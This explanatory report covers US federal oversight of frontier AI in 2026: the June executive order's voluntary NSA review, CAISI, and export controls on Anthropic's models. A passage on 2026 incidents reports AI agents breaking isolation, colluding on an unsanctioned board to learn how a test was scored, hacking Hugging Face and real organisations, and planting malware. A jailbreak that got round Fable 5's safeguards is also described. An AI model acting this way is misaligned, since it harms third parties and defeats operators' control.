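# Federal regulation of frontier AI developers in the United States, and the search for common standards among democracies

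## What federal oversight of frontier AI means, and what exists today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI make up most of the small group in the United States. Federal oversight means any power the national government, as distinct from the states, has over how these companies build, test and release their models.

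As of 4 December 2026, federal oversight of frontier AI is limited. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. President Trump has signed Executive Order 14409 (June 2026), which includes a voluntary review, and a voluntary accord with company heads. The Commerce Department has used export controls against a released model once, and a small office in the department tests models that developers agree to hand over. Several states have their own laws. Congress is considering bills, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers have not settled which ideas belong in a final law or whether federal rules should displace state ones.

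This debate does not concern most companies that use AI. A bank that scores loan applications with software, for example, already answers to a banking regulator that understands lending. A frontier model, however, has no single use. The same system that helps a programmer find and fix a security hole can help an intruder find and exploit it, and such abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models. Lawmakers are concerned about catastrophic risk, which most US bills define as a foreseeable risk of at least about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

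To cover these companies and exempt the rest, several laws use a training-compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), above which a model falls under the law. Compute is a rough proxy for capability. Developers can estimate it before training starts, unlike the results of tests on a finished model, but a smaller, better-designed model may outperform an older one that exceeds the threshold. Some drafters also add a criterion for company size. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill of June 2026, is aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

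### The tools, from disclosure to prohibition

Governments have long regulated dangerous products, and nearly every proposal for frontier AI borrows a regulatory tool from an older industry. The table lists these tools from mildest to most forceful.

| Tool | How it works | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes set information about its product | Nutrition labels on packaged food |
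| Incident reporting | The company tells the government when something goes wrong | Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a crash at once |
| Outside audit | An independent firm checks the company's practices | Accounting firms audit the books of listed companies |
| Pre-release review | Officials examine the product before the public gets it, without having to approve it | Supplement makers must send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 75 days before they sell a new dietary ingredient |
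| Emergency order | Officials suspend a product that is already in use | The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes |
| Licensing | Nobody may sell the product until the government says yes | The FDA must approve a new drug before it goes on sale |
| Prohibition | Nobody may make or sell the product at all | The United States banned lead paint for homes in 1978 |

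AI disclosure usually consists of two documents, which Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). A safety framework sets out how the company evaluates and handles catastrophic risks, and a model card accompanies each release with the model's capabilities, limits and test results. Bullock also uses xAI to show how weak disclosure can be on its own. California already requires a published framework, but xAI complies with a bare document that describes its practices in general terms, and nobody in the state government can realistically make it write a better one.

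Incident reporting covers events that a company might prefer to keep quiet, such as the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters that in effect make up the model). An audit is meant to check that the developer meets both duties. As in accounting, auditors have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them, and Bullock expects them to compete on leniency unless someone oversees them. One proposed remedy is an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government would license to assess a developer's safety measures continuously and that could lose its licence.

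None of these three tools delays a release. Pre-release review may delay one by weeks, but it lets officials learn what a model can do before criminals and foreign governments do. If officials dislike what they find and the developer disagrees, review alone gives them no power to do anything further.

Emergency orders and licensing can both keep a model from the public, but they differ in who has to act. Under an emergency power, a developer can release a model unless officials find a danger and act in time. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, an order issued after release cannot recall the copies. Under licensing, a developer must wait for the government's approval. This protects the public from dangers officials have not yet noticed, but it also delays harmless models and requires expertise that an understaffed agency may not have. Senator Bernie Sanders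 has proposed a prohibition, which would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.

### What a president can do without Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch, and it binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president power over that company. A president can tell federal agencies to test every model that developers offer them, but needs authority from an act of Congress to make developers offer their models or to fine them for releasing one without permission.

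The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, because neither a statute nor the president's own constitutional powers authorised the seizure. A general licensing system for AI models, created by executive order alone, would face the same objection.

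So presidents have turned to older statutes. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industrial production for national defence. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that this went too far, because earlier administrations had used the act for tangible supply and production crises and it gave no authority to regulate AI. The Trump administration turned to export controls in June 2026, when it barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to one of its models. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime, built on powers written without frontier AI in mind and with no due process for the company. He objects to the improvisation but leaves open whether the decision itself was justified. His objection is strong whatever the danger was, since courts have grown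 sceptical of agencies that read broad new powers into old laws.

The government also has leverage as a customer. A national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs agency heads to terminate contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's policies. This matters to developers with defence business, but it is no substitute for a rule on model releases. Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

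### From a reporting duty to a voluntary testing office

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained the nearest thing to a binding federal duty that frontier developers have faced. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. Covington, a law firm, explained in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the duty was ongoing and extended to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its dangerous behaviour. The firm expected the duty not to apply to most AI systems, but noted that the agency could widen the technical conditions later. On the ladder above, this was disclosure to the government only, and the order claimed no power to stop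 a release.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute remained. The Commerce Department had set it up after the order, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under them, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they also did not provide for the public to learn about the testing, and they left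 some frontier companies out.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had too often been used as a pretext for regulation. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the office a more commercial role than before. CAISI is to be industry's main contact in government, help write voluntary standards, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

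CAISI continued and expanded its testing, announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. An outside evaluator without the government's standing would struggle to get this kind of access.

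CAISI also helps to build tests. With Scale AI, a data company, it developed a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them and found that the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

CAISI depends on developers' consent. It cannot compel them to submit a model, order changes, issue fines or delay a release. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets mandatory national safety standards. CAISI tests models, but it has stopped publishing the results and has no authority to set mandatory standards.

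The US center for AI safety was in poor condition by late 2026. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (8 November) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the center no longer published its safety reports. By October its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

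Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear findings will be softened to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Outsiders have no good way to tell which view is right because there are no published reports to compare.

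On 20 March, before Fall's appointment, the White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of legislative recommendations to Congress with no legal force. The framework covers child safety, electricity prices, copyright, free speech and job training, and asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It says Congress should create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and should rely on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards. Its only recommendation on frontier models is that national security agencies should have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do and should plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers.

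The White House wanted to bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. That reasoning implies that AI development is a federal responsibility. But *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that the White House document leaves open when or how Congress would take it up. The CSET analysts suspected that the administration would prefer that nobody did.

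### What changed in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, when the framework was weeks old. Bullock describes the model's cyber capabilities as unprecedented and dates a sharp change in Washington to that month. The administration had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, but senior officials now talked of balancing innovation with safety, and some considered mandatory FDA-style licensing before release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that she decided to back the Great American AI Act because of Mythos. Her Republican co-sponsor had tried for months to get any Democrat to join.

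After Mythos raised a question about what people might do with a model, the next event involved models acting without being told to. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed an attack that had lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI published its account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August.

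METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mostly trying to work out how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. This is hardly reassuring, since every evaluation is scored and the same ordinary motive could arise in any of them.

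Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had placed in a public code library ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

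No federal AI statute required either company to report any of this. On 16 October, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency responded with ten recommended practices for developers who train or test AI agents. The agencies defined a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the computer system is the target of a conventional cyberattack but the source of a control incident. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any misconfiguration, to be able to shut agents down quickly, to confirm containment before work resumes, and to notify the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists the practices, including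 notification, as voluntary.

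## The June 2026 executive order and its voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the closest thing the federal government has to a standing procedure for examining frontier models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) fills three pages in the Federal Register, and most of it is about defending computer networks. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting military and civilian systems. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can pool the software flaws that AI finds, confirm them and distribute patches. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 deals with frontier developers, and the only danger it addresses is hacking.

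The reason for that focus is Anthropic's model Mythos. It could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, so Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave a preview to 150 key players in cyber defence, who could patch the vulnerabilities first, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Section 3 turns that improvised arrangement into a government procedure in which officials see the model first and selected defenders see it next.

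### From 90 days to 30

The White House had a nearly identical order ready in late May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing. Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, lobbied against it overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump withdrew it hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he disliked certain aspects of it, and that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

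The May draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to others. The main change over the following days was to cut this limit to 30 days in the June order. Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Developers release new models every few months, so a 90-day wait could have taken up much of the time between releases.

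Both versions were voluntary, however, and both disclaimed any licensing requirement. A developer that disliked the 90 days could have declined the review. The industry's allies still fought hard over its length, which suggests they expected refusal to be difficult in practice.

### The review, step by step

The review begins with a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's ability to perform advanced cyber tasks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop it. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the order contains no other definition and no training-compute threshold, and the test is secret, a developer cannot work out in advance whether a model will be covered.

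The NSA director then decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that developers can decline to join the programme but cannot stop their models from being labelled as covered. The order's text supports his reading, though the label by itself imposes no duty. The NSA would also struggle to measure an unreleased model that the developer had not handed over. The order's drafters seem to have anticipated this, since developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.

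Once a model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and permitted use. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports wrongly described the period as 30 days before public release, which could come later or never. If a company plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, it may give officials access from 1 September, regardless of when the public gets it.

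In the last step, the developer and the government choose those partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and an earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that could use such models. But the order contains no criteria for who qualifies and no limit on how long the partners' early access may last. Just Security warns that a developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to these partners indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman soon urged companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection.

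The four steps do not cover what happens if officials find something alarming. The developer has no obligation to fix it, and the order gives nobody the power to stop the release.

### What the disclaimer of licensing does

Section 3 ends with a rule of construction, a clause that governs how officials and judges should interpret the rest of the text. Meant to reassure the industry, it bars them from reading the section to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An agency that demanded a permit before release therefore could not cite section 3 as its authority.

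Trump gave up very little by signing an order that made the review voluntary. The order invokes no specific statute, so licensing under it would have met the same objection as Truman's seizure of the steel mills, that the president was acting without authority from Congress. According to Just Security, courts would probably have blocked any attempt at once.

The clause is also narrow, because it limits only section 3, while section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the clause. The actions did contradict the impression the clause gave, but its wording did not rule them out.

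A developer could not easily sue the government for ignoring the clause, because Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. The company would have to base its case on a statute or the Constitution. Trump or a successor can revoke the whole order with a signature. The clause also does not bind Congress, where some members want to make NSA review mandatory.

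### The companion memorandum

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the same document that directs agency heads to drop contractors whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy. Its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, it instructs the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff have broad access to the most advanced frontier models, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs the NSA, the intelligence director and the defence and energy secretaries to work with companies to secure data centres and AI technology. This work could include joint testing and research.

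The NSA therefore decides which models count as dangerous, helps to protect the companies that build them, and belongs to an intelligence community that has been ordered to use them. One advantage is that an agency that works with a model every day will understand it better than one that sees it for a month. But the arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers endangers hospitals and banks, but it is useful to the NSA, which may prefer that few others have it.

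### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which should turn section 3 into working rules. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Staff went through it with companies the next day. Nvidia employees attended, and the discussion touched on open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details.

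The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official responded that the White House did not have to publish the framework just because it was unclassified. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* foresaw that a company outside the meeting would have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms it could not read.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. Hale (2026) reported the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The first release came within two weeks, and nearly all of its 132 pages were blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it beyond the names of two White House technology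 officials who had taken part in the conversation. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The most recent public statement from the agencies behind the review is about cryptography. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that US developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies and the companies together concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not say which cryptographic systems were affected. Officials and developers evidently do examine dangerous findings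 together, and the government can tell the public about it when it wants to. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a White House meeting with companies the next day about carrying out the separate voluntary accord.

The review is hard to judge partly because it is unclear which models it covers. Sacks wrote in June that the order was meant only for models with a real jump in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not for incremental versions, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models and declined to name the companies taking part. The two remarks suggest programmes of very different size, although access to a model is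 not the same as designation.

It is also unclear how long a review can last. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) observes that outsiders do not know when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, or what happens when time runs out. She proposes letting the developer release the model at that point unless the government names a legal power to stop it.

Officials have not said whether an allied government can be a trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the possibility that the framework bars developers from sharing models with any foreign government. That would matter a great deal to Britain, whose own institute tests advanced models and needs early access for the same reasons the US government does.

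### The case for the order

Supporters can point first to speed, since Mythos appeared in April and the government had a procedure by August, while Congress had passed nothing. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects the views of experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Most saw the order as an institutional foundation for later measures.

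The NSA is also a sensible choice to review models' hacking ability. Its staff know which attacks would work against real systems, and they can compare a model with methods that no university or company may see. Keeping the tests secret is useful too, because publishing them would show adversaries what the government fears and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, praised the decision to give the NSA this work but criticized the administration for rebuilding what it had dismantled a year earlier.

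The claim that the review does not delay developers persuaded Sacks and appeals to some people who usually favour regulation. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed an approach that avoids mandatory licensing. The 30 days add no delay if a company runs them alongside its own final tests. The claim is weaker for the partner stage, which has no time limit, and by the end of June OpenAI had held back a general release at the government's request.

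### The case against it

Critics disagree about whether the order does too little or too much. Senator Sanders said it does almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw it as a win for the military-industrial complex that gives officials new ways to control AI. These complaints are compatible, since the order has no statute behind it that would place a duty on developers and no published rules, which leaves few limits on officials. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) therefore calls the result involuntary licensing in practice.

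Funding is also a problem. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The service also warns that gathering sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Poor funding would make those details harder to protect.

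The order selects models for review only by their cyber capability, which leaves out much of what worries lawmakers. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Theo Bearman, one of the experts in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, wants the test to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomous AI research. O'Brien adds that companies use their strongest models internally, often long before release, and may never release some of them. The summer's break-ins support his point, because they happened during the developers' own tests, and a review tied to a release date does little to prevent such accidents.

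Bearman also wants agencies to use the full 30 days, and he argues that longer access generally helps evaluators understand a model's risks more thoroughly. Outside evaluators who work with developers have already found it hard to reach firm conclusions in the time they get, and the order gives them no role in the government's benchmarking. A shorter review delays a release less, but if Bearman is right about longer access, the cut from 90 days to 30 also made the review less likely to find problems.

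The lack of outside checks makes all these problems harder to detect. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the present rules nobody outside would know if it had. Smaller developers worry that the government may be deciding in private who gets a head start, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In June, officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

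National security does not require this much secrecy. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government has for decades published technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She asks for similar disclosure for these reviews, including yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. Congress could use those figures to check whether 30-day reviews had stretched to 60 days, and publishing them would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

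## Export controls on Anthropic's models and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

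The dispute began after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and David Sacks said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

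Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models. The law firm HSF Kramer says the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

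On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that he could change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

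By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's final letter cites three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane represented a customer that sued over the ban, so it is not a neutral observer, but the letter's last paragraph does include this reservation.

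### OpenAI's limited preview

Before OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to restrict it to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

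According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the preview opened to around 20 organisations on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback on them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the flagship version had found bugs in two web browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. The company accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a general release but said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

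CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given a green light. A White House official objected to the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release and to whom. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

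### How a letter can impose a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology leave the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this through published regulations, which list controlled items and restricted destinations. BIS can act faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, and a company that ignores it risks criminal penalties.

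BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter was the same kind of letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The 2018 act permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a BIS regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about that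 risk, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against foreigners of every nationality. The risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia does not obviously justify cutting off a software company's staff in Canada.

The letter also went through fewer checks than an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need those departments' sign-off and that this one did not go through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

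### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, unless that person is a lawful permanent resident. For example, if a Boston company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India.

The rule fits model weights well, because someone who has the weights can run the model. But Fable's users never received the weights. They sent prompts to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to call a release, since BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count. The export rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export definition, even though a skilled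 engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

BIS's guidance also complicates the department's position. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had this power.

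The government has two plausible replies. One is that access can transfer some of a model's capability through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But extraction is also possible, though laborious, in the object-code example, and the law disregards it there, which weakens this reply.

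Rozenshtein raises a better legal argument for the controls. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. Working attack code written by a model might therefore qualify as technology. But the letter restricted whole models and did not mention particular outputs. The argument would more easily justify an order to block dangerous answers to foreigners than a ban on every answer, unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

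No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, and its lawyers discuss it in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore still apply its legal theory to future models.

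Anthropic had few good options. It could apply for a licence, or appeal within BIS to the under secretary, who reports to the official who signed the letter. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions in court. Anthropic could still claim that the department acted outside its statute or violated the Constitution, but such claims are hard to win, and a case could easily outlast the commercial life of a model. HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating may work better than suing.

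### Why Americans and allies lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could either keep serving users and risk breaking the law, or turn the models off. Amazon's cloud division, which resells the models, said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

A nationality check at login would not have solved the problem for business customers. Many companies connect their own software to a model, so a foreign employee or contractor may be using Fable without an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to trace all such connections. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship, which could make it easier to apply a future order only to foreigners.

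The ban applied equally to allies and adversaries. The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the directive made no exception for British nationals. Axios reported that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Mythos 5 came back on 26 June for a set of American organisations, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners. OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-5.6 preview had a similar effect, listing "global partners" among those who had to wait.

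Fable was offline for 18 days, which most users could tolerate, but the lasting damage is to confidence. Hospital networks and ministries abroad now know that the US government can withdraw an American model on a Friday evening without publishing its reasons. HSF Kramer told businesses to make contingency plans, and RANE, a risk-intelligence company, warned that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. R Street objects that export controls need physical chokepoints and work poorly for software. That objection is strong for open-weight models, but the Fable shutdown showed that access to a model can be cut off when it runs only on its developer's servers.

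### The argument that this is licensing without a statute

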